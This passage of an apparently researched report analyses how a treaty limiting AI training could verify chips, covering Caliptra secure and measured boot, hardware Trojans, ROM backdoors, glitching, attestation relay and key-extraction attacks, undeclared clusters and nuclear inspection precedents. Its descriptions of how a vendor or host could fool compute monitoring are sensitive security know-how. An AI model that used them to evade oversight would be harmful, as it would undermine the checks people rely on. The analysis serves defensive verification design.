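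In passive mode, the surrounding chip's ROM passes the hash of the owner's key to Caliptra, and a dishonest vendor could make the ROM pass a different hash. This would change the first-code key's certificate, which contains a second hash covering the owner's key and the source of the key's hash. A verifier that knew the agreed settings could calculate the correct second hash and reject a report that didn't match it.

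### What the specification leaves to others

CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes attacks that open the chip's package or remove its layers. A host state with a good laboratory could attempt both. In the specification, CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to shield the fuses well enough that reading them destroys the chip, but they have to design and test that shielding themselves.

Attacks from outside the package, such as glitching, are within scope. In glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to make it skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures and acknowledges that an attacker in the supply chain has practically unlimited time to keep trying.

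The fuses store the device secret in encrypted form, but every chip of the same model may use the same decryption key. CHIPS Alliance would prefer a key unique to each chip. It warns that any secret built into the common design offers little protection, because an attacker can extract it by taking one chip apart without anyone noticing the loss.

Manufacturing is mostly the vendor's responsibility. The specification doesn't cover how a factory integrates Caliptra into a chip, tests the finished chip or protects the device secrets. Two chips could therefore contain identical Caliptra code but differ greatly in security.

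### The 2023 security review

Two consultants from NCC Group spent 30 person-days examining Caliptra's ROM and firmware in August and September 2023. They looked briefly at the signature-checking circuits but didn't examine the rest of the hardware. Kisliakov and colleagues report 26 findings: none critical, two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

One of the high-risk flaws could have let a malicious surrounding chip run unsigned code on Caliptra. The chip and Caliptra shared a hashing circuit, and Caliptra's check that it had exclusive use of the circuit left a short gap. By interfering during that gap, the chip could make Caliptra verify a clean image but load a malicious one. A treaty verifier would fear this kind of attack from a dishonest vendor. The other flaw was in the records behind the report keys, where a change to one branch could affect another. A report might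 then carry a signature that didn't match the public key in its certificate.

According to the review's summary, the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October 2023, although the table of findings marks one informational item as an accepted risk. The team could still correct the ROM because version 1.0 had not yet come out, but the same flaw in a finished chip's ROM would be permanent.

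The reviewers praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. But the code contained hundreds of sections that bypass some of Rust's protections, and the reviewers didn't have time to check them all. They were less impressed by the defences against glitching, which covered only some of the important functions, and compared adding these defences one by one to whack-a-mole.

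The review is reassuring about version 1, but it was limited to 30 days' work and came too early to cover subsystem mode or the ML-DSA signatures. Bryankel says that outside companies formally verify each release and that the project publishes its test results. For a treaty, it is more useful that China could do its own review without the four companies' permission.

### Signature methods that can't be changed later

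The ROM contains the code that checks signatures, so a chip's signature methods must stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. Version 2 combines ECC with a quantum-resistant method. The chip's certificates use ECC and ML-DSA. The vendor can sign firmware with ECC and either ML-DSA or LMS, an older method based only on hashes.

A large enough quantum computer could break ECC. ML-DSA is meant to resist such a machine because its security depends on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that a quantum computer couldn't solve these problems quickly, so someone may find a fast method during a chip's life.

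ECC mainly protects against someone finding a way to break ML-DSA on an ordinary computer. It would be a poor backup against a quantum attack on ML-DSA, because a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out that attack could very probably break ECC too.

LMS would be a safer second signature scheme for firmware than ML-DSA because it doesn't depend on lattices. The vendor probably has to choose it at the factory, since the hash in the fuses covers either LMS keys or ML-DSA keys. Each LMS key can sign 32,768 images, which is plenty for firmware. But each LMS key is made up of one-time keys, and using one of those twice could let someone forge a signature. A joint body with signing devices in several countries would have to make sure that no two devices used the same one-time key.

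The certificates have no LMS option. If someone broke both ECC and ML-DSA, they could calculate a chip's private identity keys from its public ones and sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. A firmware update couldn't fix this, because the ROM creates the LDevID and first-code certificates.

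## What can a dishonest vendor still do?

Suppose the states have taken all the precautions described so far: no company can sign firmware alone, and both sides have reproduced the firmware's hash from public source code and enrolled each chip's key together. The vendor still wrote the boot ROM and designed the circuits, and every later check relies on both.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) states that nobody had reported one in the wild, although inserting one takes only basic tools. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a good Trojan is hard to notice and a treaty would give governments a strong reason to plant one.

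### Four hidden flaws

The vendor could write a boot ROM that also accepts signatures made with a second, secret key. Engineers at the data centre could then load the altered management firmware from the toy example without any treaty signer's approval. Secure boot would miss this because the ROM itself checks the signatures. Measured boot would catch it if the ROM still recorded the correct measurement, since the report would contain 46 instead of 45. But the vendor could also make the ROM record 45 whenever it finds a signature made with the secret key.

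Testing is unlikely to expose such a ROM. Suppose it skips the signature check when the firmware file contains a particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

A dishonest vendor could also build a hashing circuit that reports a false measurement. For example, the circuit might return 45, the hash of the accepted firmware, for any firmware that contains a secret marker. Measured boot would not detect the altered firmware. Secure boot would detect it if the signature check used a separate circuit that hashes correctly. If both use the same circuit, the host can attach the accepted firmware's signatures to the altered firmware, and the check will pass because they match the false hash.

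The vendor could also leave an undeclared debug mode in the chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues explain that designers add wiring and registers for testing a chip's internal state. A finished chip should lock this access, but a secret pattern of signals on its pins could reopen it. The host would start the chip with accepted firmware, let it record the correct hash, and then use the debug mode to change the operation counter in memory. Neither secure boot nor measured boot would detect this change. Caliptra erases its secrets when debugging is unlocked, but only if the chip signals the unlock to Caliptra.

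Finally, the vendor could publish code with a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. For example, the counter might reset to zero when a job uses an unusual combination of settings. If neither state's experts notice, all the signers approve the code and the chip reports the expected hash, so neither method detects the flaw. The flawed code is at least public, and the states can repair it later if it is in updatable firmware.

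| Hidden flaw | Does secure boot catch it? | Does measured boot catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| ROM accepts a secret key | No | Only if the ROM still measures honestly |
| Circuit reports a false measurement | Only if the signature check uses a separate, honest hashing circuit | No |
| Undeclared debug mode | No | No |
| Deliberate flaw in published code | No | No |

A vendor can cheat without touching the boot process. Baker and colleagues point out that it might understate a chip's performance. If it rated a chip at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second but the chip could sustain 5 × 10¹⁴, a data centre with 20,000 of these chips could perform an extra 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, and inspectors who estimated computation from chip-hours would miss them. Inspectors could roughly check the rating by comparing the chip with known models.

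The host also has reason to worry, because an American vendor could design a circuit that stops a chip in a Chinese data centre when a particular sequence of numbers passes through it. Neither secure boot nor measured boot would detect the circuit, because the firmware would be unchanged.

### Why the first code can't vouch for itself

Baker and colleagues observe that firmware "attests to itself", so malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious. They compare this to a compiler that hides its own Trojan.

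Suppose the vendor publishes the boot ROM's source code, and both states use it to calculate that the ROM's hash should be 61. They then request the ROM's hash from a chip. The answer comes from the ROM, or from code that the ROM started, so a malicious ROM can make the chip return 61. Requesting the ROM's full contents doesn't help, because the chip could send inspectors a stored clean copy while running a different one.

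The states therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the chip's own code. Baker and colleagues suggest taking the chip apart and imaging the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part with the first start-up code. They still expect attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering.

### Open designs

If the vendor publishes the chip's design, rival experts can look for hidden keys and debug modes. But the design takes several forms. Engineers first describe the circuit in a text similar to source code. Software converts this text into a list of logic gates and their connections, then into a layout, a geometric plan of every layer. The factory makes the chip from the layout. Experts who read only the original text would miss a Trojan that someone added to the layout.

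The states can check firmware by repeating the build and comparing hashes. This is much harder with chips. Baker and colleagues note that design software may give a different result each time, and that running it for a modern chip can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Experts can also miss a flaw in the text itself. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can go undetected until the chips are in use. Checking still takes a lot of skilled labour, though language models now help engineers plan security tests and prepare mathematical proofs.

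Vendors will resist publishing their designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that vendors may lose less by publishing than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. They also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. A chip might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra while its other processors start without waiting for Caliptra's approval. The states would also need to examine how Caliptra connects to those processors.

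### Taking chips apart

To check that finished chips match the published design, inspectors could destroy a random sample:

1. They choose the chips and send them to a laboratory.
2. The laboratory removes one layer at a time and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope.
3. Software compares the photographs with the published layout.
4. Experts confirm that the layout implements the published circuit and contains nothing else.

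The chip industry already uses similar methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. But the work is slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by removing different layers from different copies of the chip, or by imaging only the security components. The first option destroys more chips, and the second could miss a debug circuit elsewhere on the chip.

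Reading the images is difficult too. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) explains that recognition software often performs poorly when the manufacturer, production process or microscope settings change. It proposes training the software on artificial images. Software trained this way did better on real images than software trained on a limited set of real ones. The artificial images also disguise the original design, so its owner can share the trained software with laboratories it doesn't trust. A rival state's laboratory would still need the layout for the comparison.

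Even good images may not reveal a Trojan. Designers build circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied images of four chips from production processes ranging from 90 to 28 nanometres. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the small vertical connections in each type. All four chips used pairs of cells with different functions that looked almost the same. In the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs had identical patterns. Most of the lookalikes were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on a bit unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

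The researchers then altered the layout of a small processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made every privilege check succeed, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processors, but the images of the individual cells suggest that an inspector would see nothing wrong.

If designers avoided the lookalike cells, any swap would leave a visible difference. Excluding all nine cell types in the five identical pairs increased the 28-nanometre processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%.

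This defence assumes that the designer is honest and the attacker can only swap cells. Under a treaty, the rival state would have to check that the vendor's layout avoids cells that look alike. A dishonest factory could also alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary images don't show. More sensitive imaging can reveal some of these changes, but it costs more. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as features shrink, and the best AI chips have much smaller features than the chips they studied.

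Inspectors can also look inside a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits from behind, even after the chip is in a finished product (Huang, 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*). Inspectors could check far more chips for added circuitry this way, but they would probably miss two swapped cells because infrared images have limited resolution.

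The inspectors might also lie. An inspector who has destroyed a chip may be unable to prove what was in it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post, suggests registering every chip in a batch, secretly including some altered ones, and using public random numbers to help select chips. The altered chips could test whether a laboratory finds the alterations. The post leaves open how to guard against false accusations. If a Trojan is in every chip, the accused state can look for it in another one, but if it was in a single chip, the inspection has already destroyed the best evidence.

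### A flaw in every chip or only a few

Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on individual chips, because it can affect an entire production run. Such a backdoor is also easier to sample, because if all 20,000 chips contain the same hidden circuit, a laboratory needs to examine only one. That would cost $30,000 plus the laboratory work, but recognizing the circuit is difficult.

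If only ten chips contain it, inspectors would have to destroy about 5,200 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. (The simpler inspection formula gives about 6,000 because it assumes the same chip can be picked twice.) Those 5,200 chips would cost about $156 million and make up about a quarter of the data centre's chips. Ten chips are too few to hide a large training run, but they might be enough to steal a model or sabotage a job.

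Altering only a few chips is harder for the vendor, though. Factories print circuits using masks, patterned plates that they reuse throughout a production run, so a special circuit would normally need its own masks. Petrie and Aarne see this as an advantage of putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip, because the same masks then print both and nobody can divert some AI chips before the guarantee processor is in place.

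A vendor could get around this by building the hidden circuit into every chip and using fuses to activate it in only a few. Inspectors could find the circuit in any chip they took apart, but they wouldn't know which others had it switched on.

### Supervising the factory

Inspectors could also monitor chips during production. A patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, describes a method meant to detect swapped or additional masks. The method compares a three-dimensional image of the chip, built from measurements taken on the production line, with one built from the design. Inspectors could check many more chips this way than by taking them apart afterwards.

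The inspectors would need to trust the measuring equipment, which normally belongs to the factory, and the factory would have to reveal some of its trade secrets. Supervision also comes too late for chips already in data centres. If the vendor put the Trojan in the design itself, the two images would match.

The vendor could instead add a circuit that detects changes made during manufacture. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that a dishonest factory could alter the detection circuit too, so that it never raises an alarm.

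Research on Trojans often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, as Sisejkovic et al. and Dorschel et al. do. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to measure the severity of threats when attackers at different stages of the supply chain work together. Such collusion is closer to the situation under a treaty, where one government might direct all the attackers.

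### Programmable chips and competing makers

A guarantee processor could run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest this because both states could inspect the configuration, and the chip's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The states could also use different configurations that do the same job, so a vendor trying to tamper with the operation counter wouldn't know in advance which part of the chip would contain it.

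The FPGA still has some fixed circuits, including those that load the configuration, and a Trojan in them could affect any configuration. FPGAs are also slower than purpose-built chips, so they suit a guarantee processor better than the AI chip it monitors.

Petrie and Aarne also propose using several guarantee processors from different makers. Each runs the same instructions, and the device compares their results. If an American processor counts 500 operations and a Chinese one counts 1,000, the states know something is wrong. With a third processor, the device can follow the majority.

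Suppose each of three makers has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least two are dishonest, and could therefore outvote the third, is 2.8%. That chance would be much higher if one government controlled two of the makers. If all three processors must agree before the AI chip can run, a single dishonest one can stop it, and the chance of at least one is 27%. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk of sabotage.

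The processors would all produce the same wrong result if they ran published code with the same deliberate flaw, or if the AI chip sent them the same false data. Both states would also need to trust the circuit that compares the results.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, reviewed the available defences from chip design through to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most damage. It also suggests that neutral third parties carry out verification, though rival states would have as much trouble agreeing on a neutral inspector as on a neutral signer. It seems more practical for the states to examine a small guarantee processor very closely and accept weaker assurance about the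 AI chip, provided the processor can see all the data entering and leaving that chip.

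## What can a dishonest host state still do?

Even if the vendor is honest and the chips contain no hidden flaws, the chips still run in buildings that the host state controls. Their designers mostly didn't plan for an attacker who has years of unsupervised physical access.

### What physical possession gives a state

The host controls the power, so it can restart a chip at any time, which clears the boot registers. It can copy the firmware memory and restore the old copy later. Every message between a chip and a foreign inspector crosses the host's network, where staff can delay it, drop it or send it to a different machine. The host also decides who enters the building, and it may own other buildings that it has not declared.

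Gu and colleagues list what an attacker who controls a server can do to an NVIDIA GPU, and most of it would be routine work for a host state's engineers. The attacker can replace the GPU's firmware, disconnect and reconnect the GPU, or remove it from the server. NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to keep data secret and unaltered despite such attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the chip will keep working or responding.

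It also doesn't cover attacks that open the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That risk might deter a criminal with one stolen chip, but a state could buy 100 spare chips for $3 million, ruin 99 of them while learning the method, and then use it in its data centre. The state would have years to practise, while inspectors might visit for a few days at a time.

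### Five ways to evade the check

The table compares secure boot and measured boot when the host tries to get around them without having extracted any keys.

| What the host does | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the check | The chip runs any firmware | The next report shows it, if the chip measures its security settings first |
| Stays silent | The chip still refuses unsigned firmware, but the verifier learns nothing | The verifier notices, if it knows the chip exists and when its report is due |
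| Restores old firmware | The chip runs it unless a version counter prevents this | The next report contains the old hash |
| Answers from another chip | No effect, because the chip makes its decision alone | The verifier notices only if it knows which key belongs to which chip |
| Changes the firmware after a report | The new firmware still needs a valid signature | The verifier sees nothing until the next report, and the host may have changed it back by then |

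The host may not need an attack to disable secure boot. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often has an option to turn it off, and they count using that option as tampering. If there is no such option, the host can try glitching. Petrie and Aarne warn that this may get an unprotected chip to accept unsigned firmware. If the measuring code still works, measured boot then reports a hash of 46 instead of 45. If the host has disabled measurement too, the chip can't produce an acceptable report.

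A version counter in fuses is a strong defence against old firmware, but some computers keep their counters in a separate flash memory chip instead. *Hello Again* (2026) reports weaknesses in such flash chips and in how Intel and AMD systems use them. The AMD flaw allowed an attack even when the flash chip was sound. A treaty chip should therefore keep its counter inside its own package.

AMD's server processors add another defence by building the version number into the key that signs reports. In simplified form, the chip hashes a root secret 247 times for version 8 and 248 times for version 7. Version 8 can compute version 7's secret with one more hash, but the hash can't be reversed, so old firmware can't sign reports as version 8. This defence fails if someone extracts the root secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) did so on one generation of AMD processors, starting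 from outdated firmware. On a chip with a similar flaw, the host would need to run the old version only once.

### When a chip stops reporting

A missing report is evidence only if the verifier expected one. If the host has declared 20,000 chips that report every week and only 19,600 reports arrive, the verifier knows that 400 chips need an explanation. Without that declaration, the verifier would see 19,600 clean reports and no sign that any were missing.

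Baker and colleagues would require organisations to declare the large clusters they own, but consider a register of individual chips helpful, not strictly necessary. Such a register seems close to essential for measured boot, because each chip reports separately. A host might object that declaring its data centres would reveal military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same risk.

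Some chips will be silent because they or their cables have failed. Suppose the treaty lets 2% of the chips, or 400, be out of service at any time. If all 400 were secretly working, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 5% of the limit for one training run, so a small allowance for breakdowns is tolerable. The parties could also assume that a silent chip is working at full speed and add those operations to the host's largest declared training run. The host could avoid this by showing inspectors the broken chip.

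A treaty could treat a failure to report as a violation in itself, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chip was doing. Baker and colleagues suggest responding gradually when the evidence is ambiguous. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks there, and only then call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

The host government might blame a violation on the company that runs the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory, since a government should normally notice them before a foreign verifier does. If the government says nothing about 8,000 chips that have stopped reporting, its silence suggests that it is involved.

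### Answers from another machine

A valid report shows which key signed it, but not where the chip is. The host could move a declared chip to an undisclosed building, where it could continue to answer correctly. The host could also redirect a request from one machine to another.

Commercial systems are also vulnerable to redirection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways for a protocol to tie an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from passing on a genuine server's report while the customer's data went to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes this to the protocol checking whether software is intact but not where the server is.

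Requiring a separate answer from every listed key helps only while the keys stay inside the chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the key-extraction attack Imamura cites worked on fully updated Intel servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged an attestation on an Intel server using $159 of parts, which took one brief visit to install.

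The vendors replied that their products aren't meant to resist these attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel left its position on physical attacks unchanged. AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy. In December 2025 it released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

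These attacks targeted server processors, so they don't show that anyone can extract an AI chip's own key. But NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a protected server processor. Chuang and colleagues used a report from a GPU in another computer to pass NVIDIA's check while running work without any protection.

One recommended defence is to check that a machine is in a secure location, or to accept only processors from a list of machines known to be in one. Sakurai, who doesn't expect a robust hardware fix in 2026, also relies on guarded buildings. These defences assume that the organisation running the building is honest, but under a treaty that organisation may be the attacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access as one way an attacker could reach a server. The building would therefore have to be secure against its own government, which requires seals, cameras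 or foreign inspectors.

### Did the firmware stay in place?

Suppose a chip reports on the first day of every month. On the second, engineers bypass its signature check and restart it with the altered firmware, and on the thirtieth they restart it with the accepted version. The reports before and after both contain 45, although the operation counter was wrong for the four weeks between the restarts. Baker and colleagues therefore want evidence that the monitoring firmware was present throughout, and they suggest four main ways to get it.

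A dishonest host state may be able to turn secure boot off. The cheapest fix is a firmware update that removes this option. The update could be installed on chips already in data centres if the vendor agrees to sign it. But vendors have tried to lock secure boot on before, and attackers found flaws in several of those attempts. The update also wouldn't stop the state from physically interfering with the signature check.

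Another possibility is a hardware counter that can only go up and adds one for every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If the number is higher in the June report than in May's, the verifier knows that the chip ran something else between the two reports. The counter has to be large enough that the host can't run it past its maximum and back to the old value. On a chip with 1.7 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to its starting value after 2.5 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take about 340 years. The chip must also save the number before it loses power, and the host can cut the power at any time. The counter needs new circuits, so it can't help with existing chips, and both states would have to examine the circuits for hidden flaws.

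The verifier could ask for reports at random times and require an answer within seconds. If restarting a chip takes several minutes, the host can't restore the accepted firmware before the deadline. A host that runs altered firmware 10% of the time has a 90% chance of escaping any one request, but only a 4% chance of escaping 30. A host that runs it 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of escaping all 30, though it would gain much less.

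Baker and colleagues caution that quick answers may not be possible if the data centre is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). Many hosts would want an air gap to protect their models. A sealed device inside the building could send the requests, but inspectors would then have to protect that device too. The method fails completely if the host extracts the key.

Electricity meters outside the chips could also show whether the chips were running continuously. If a chip's reports account for 200 hours of work in a month but the meter shows 720 hours of heavy use, the host would have to explain the other 520 hours. Meters are cheap and suit existing data centres, but they can't identify the firmware, and the host can tamper with an unsealed one. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements wrongly indicate AI training, so a treaty would need trials before it could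 set a threshold for accusing a host.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to use a chip's memory to detect restarts. When the chip starts, the verifier sends it an encrypted password, which the chip stores only in working memory, where data is lost without power. If the chip can return the password a month later, it has probably been on the whole time. An ordinary power cut would also erase the password, so even an honest host would sometimes have to explain why it was lost. The host could cheat if it found a way to copy the password out of memory.

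All these methods check for a restart or a change to the signed firmware, so they can miss a host that exploits a bug to alter the firmware in memory after it has been accepted.

### Seals and enclosures

Ansari argues that a treaty should aim to make tampering detectable, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because no hardware can be completely tamper-proof against a state. Seals could meet that standard, which seems right for mechanisms that report but not for those that block.

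Seals need inspectors, who could spy on the data centre or damage it. Nuclear inspections deal with this partly by having host representatives accompany the inspectors at all times. Repairs are also a problem, because staff have to break the seals to make them. If 2% of the 20,000 chips needed work each year, staff would have to open about 400 enclosures, or more than one a day. Someone from the verifier's side would have to watch each repair and replace the seal, or the host could disguise tampering as a repair.

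The results on server processors suggest that sealing only the AI chip isn't enough if verification also depends on the server. The enclosure would also have to cover the server's processor and memory, while leaving room for cooling and cables. Cameras could record who approaches the machines between inspections, but they would need tamper protection too.

Petrie and Aarne consider adding guarantee hardware to existing AI chips, which is quicker than building it in, but an attacker can more easily separate an added device from the chip it monitors. Putting the protection inside the chip's package leaves less for an attacker to reach, though Petrie and Aarne think a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

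The complete system has no firm price. One rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. For 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is $6–12 million, $30 million or $120 million. The highest figure allows $6,000 per chip, including its share of the enclosure.

Vendors have started to sell chips with more physical protection. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal processors designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal chips contain programmable circuits and are used in equipment such as vehicles and industrial machines. They wouldn't replace an H100, but similar protection might suit a guarantee processor.

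### Approved firmware can run a forbidden job

Even perfect boot security shows only that the monitoring program is present, not that the job is allowed. A chip with accepted firmware can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one, unless the monitoring program can tell them apart.

A host could disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Baker and colleagues warn that the monitor can't assume the data entering a cluster is the training data or that the file coming out contains the finished model. The cluster could generate its own training data, and the host could hide the new model's weights inside an output that looks harmless. The monitor therefore has to follow what happens inside the cluster.

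The host could also connect monitored chips to unmonitored ones. The unmonitored chips could exchange data without logging it, or a dishonest server processor could send instructions that no log records. Baker and colleagues suggest that each monitored chip work only with chips that have a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, the main processor could list every chip in the cluster, which would reveal any added or missing chip. The chips would then need encrypted connections or repeated checks to prevent the host from substituting another chip after the job starts.

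### Chips that nobody declared

A cluster made entirely of undeclared chips never contacts the verifier, so the verifier doesn't know that any reports are missing. Secure boot helps in this case only if the firmware itself enforces the limit.

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If all of them were as fast as the chips in this example, a register that missed 0.2% of them, or about 8,000 chips, could leave out enough for a forbidden run.

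Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. Suppose sales records show that the host has bought a million chips, and 8,000 of them are in a secret data centre. If inspectors ask to see 373 chips chosen at random from the records, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be among the 8,000 in the secret data centre. The host could say the chip was lost, so the treaty would need a limit on losses. The method also fails if the chips aren't in the records because someone smuggled them in or a domestic factory made them secretly.

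A host can split a violation between declared and undeclared chips. It might conceal 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a known data centre and perform another 5 × 10²⁵ in a hidden one. Each part is below the treaty's limit, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as looking in each place for hidden activity that reaches half the limit.

Undeclared clusters would be harder to use if their chips needed regular licences. To avoid giving the verifier a veto, Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a few of the host's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier can then see how many chips request licences. The host would want spare licensing chips in secure places, in case someone sabotaged the main ones. Chips already in use may have no licence check, and if they are also missing from the sales records,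 the verifier would have to rely on whistleblowers, satellite images and intelligence agencies to find them.

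## Can verification work without a processor both sides trust?

A treaty could avoid relying on a chip's reports about its own firmware by monitoring the data centre from outside the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends this approach. It advises researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. Each state would instead use its own processors to check the other's. One reason is that backdoors in a chip are hard to rule out. Another is the record of nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for about thirty years to build electronic devices that both sides would accept.

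### Nuclear inspection devices

A future disarmament agreement might require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a nuclear warhead. Its radiation could show this, but detailed readings would also reveal secrets of its design. Researchers therefore proposed the information barrier, a device that takes the readings, analyses them and displays only "pass" or "fail".

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that when a device measures a nuclear weapon for an inspection, the host must be sure that it leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch for faking the result. They found that no device had ever met both requirements. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser warns that a state that owns the weapon and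 builds the equipment can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". The inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, but by then it could contain secret data.

In the UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons developed an information barrier together for the first time. The two teams used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of weapons material so that they could discuss the design freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. One prototype detected the cobalt, and another was designed to measure the ratio of two types of plutonium. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams.

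Joint design doesn't prove that the device in the inspection room matches the diagrams. A UK government (2012) presentation describes a 2010 exercise in which the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. For example, the host could deliver ten devices of the same design. The inspectors would choose one at random to measure the warhead and take the other nine apart, so the device used for the measurement would never have to leave the site. If the host had rigged one device, it would have a 10% chance of cheating successfully and a 90% chance of leaving the rigged device for the inspectors to take apart. If it had rigged two, at least one would always be among the nine.

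Random selection works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device when they take it apart. It also doesn't help if all ten devices contain the same commercial chip with a hidden flaw.

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve this problem with old electronics. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in modern processors. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its entire circuit. The chip has little room for a hidden function, and it is implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist.

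The prototype sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a genuine item. If M is the measured count in a range and T is the expected count, it calculates

χ² = the sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 ranges

A high total means the object doesn't match. In the test, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 represented a fake. After 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The software is about 4,000 bytes, so an expert could read all of it.

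Inspectors would still have to confirm that they had a genuine old 6502, because manufacturers still make the chip and a new copy could contain a new flaw. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray imaging and ways to confirm a chip's age.

### Signed data from sensors

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. One state would place sensors on another's territory and receive their data. If the sensors encrypted the data, the host couldn't tell whether they were also being used to spy, but if they sent it unprotected, the host could alter it.

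*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution with two keys. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host gets a matching key that can only decrypt, so the host can read every message before passing it on but can't create a valid one. In one example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to each 48-bit message before encrypting it. A message that the host made up would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something with the required zeros.

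The monitoring state could still use the secret key to forge evidence against the host. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a later paper by Simmons, solves this by linking two or more authentication systems, with each party contributing its own. All the parties can read the data, and each has to trust only the system it contributed. A forgery would escape detection only if all of them colluded.

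An AI treaty could use the same idea by having two small devices, one from each state, sign every chip's operation count. Neither state could then forge a count alone. But Simmons assumes that the sensor works and considers only tampering with its data. If an AI chip counts only every second operation, both devices will sign the wrong total.

Signatures can also carry hidden messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a 1978 US plan that would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the United States couldn't forge, but the signatures could have contained secret information, and ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

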